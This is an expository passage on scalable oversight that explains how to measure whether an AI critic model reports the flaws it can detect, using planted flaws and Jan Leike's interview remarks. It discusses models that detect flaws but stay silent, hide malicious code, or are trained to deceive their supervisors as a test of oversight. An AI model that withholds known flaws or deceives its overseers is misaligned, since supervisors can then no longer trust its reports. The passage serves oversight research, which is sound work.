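To know how far to trust a critic's silence, a supervisor needs to know how many flaws it leaves out. Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), interviewed one of the researchers from the 2022 study about how to measure this. Leike, who was then co-leading an OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, proposed a version of the CD gap based on planted flaws:

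1. Take an answer and add a subtle flaw to it.
2. Train a model to tell flawed versions from originals, and measure its accuracy.
3. Ask the model to critique the flawed version, and count how often it mentions the flaw.
4. Compare the two results.

Leike would be very worried by a large gap, because the model would be detecting flaws without reporting them. A small gap would be somewhat reassuring. If a model had hidden malicious code in a program, a second copy of the model would presumably detect it, and a critic that reports what it detects should then expose the code.

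Leike's method has a practical advantage over the 2022 measurements because nobody has to rate the original answers. The researchers only need to be confident that the flawed version is worse, so they can use tasks that people find very hard to judge.

The two results aren't directly comparable, however. Lucky guesses raise the discriminator's accuracy, as they did for the judges of chatbot answers, but a critic will almost never name a planted flaw by luck. A gap can therefore appear even if the model reports every flaw it recognizes.

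A small gap can also mislead. If a discriminator detects 35 percent of flaws and the critic names 30 percent, the gap is 5 points, but a supervisor who relies on the critic will miss most flaws. A critic that names 80 percent of flaws when the discriminator detects 95 percent has a larger gap but is far more useful. Researchers therefore need to report both rates as well as the difference.

Leike's argument also assumes that training a discriminator will draw on any relevant information in the model, wherever it is, because training can adjust every part of the model. If a single neuron indicated the flaw, the number of examples needed to find that neuron would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. For a billion neurons, that is about 30 examples. Leike said models don't really work this way. Discriminators may also learn to use an easier cue, as the probes that partly relied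 on answer length seem to have done.

When Leike presented the idea of planted flaws in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that a detector might respond to signs of editing rather than to the flaw itself. Leike agreed that such cues could be difficult to remove and said that planted flaws should resemble natural ones. Researchers could also make harmless edits to some of the originals. A detector that responds only to editing would then reject those too.

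Filan's more basic objection was that people might train a critic to write critiques that only sound right to them, then use it to train the next critic, whose critiques would sound even more convincing. The discriminator could learn from the same mistaken judgments. The critic and the discriminator would then both be good at finding things that look like flaws, and the gap between them could be small.

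Leike called this a valid concern and one of the main problems researchers have to work out. Part of the solution was to have people check why each planted flaw makes an answer worse, which should be easier than finding the flaw. Leike also suggested training a model to deceive its supervisors to see whether their oversight methods expose it. Failure would be clear evidence of a weakness, while success would show that the methods catch the kinds of deception researchers know how to create.
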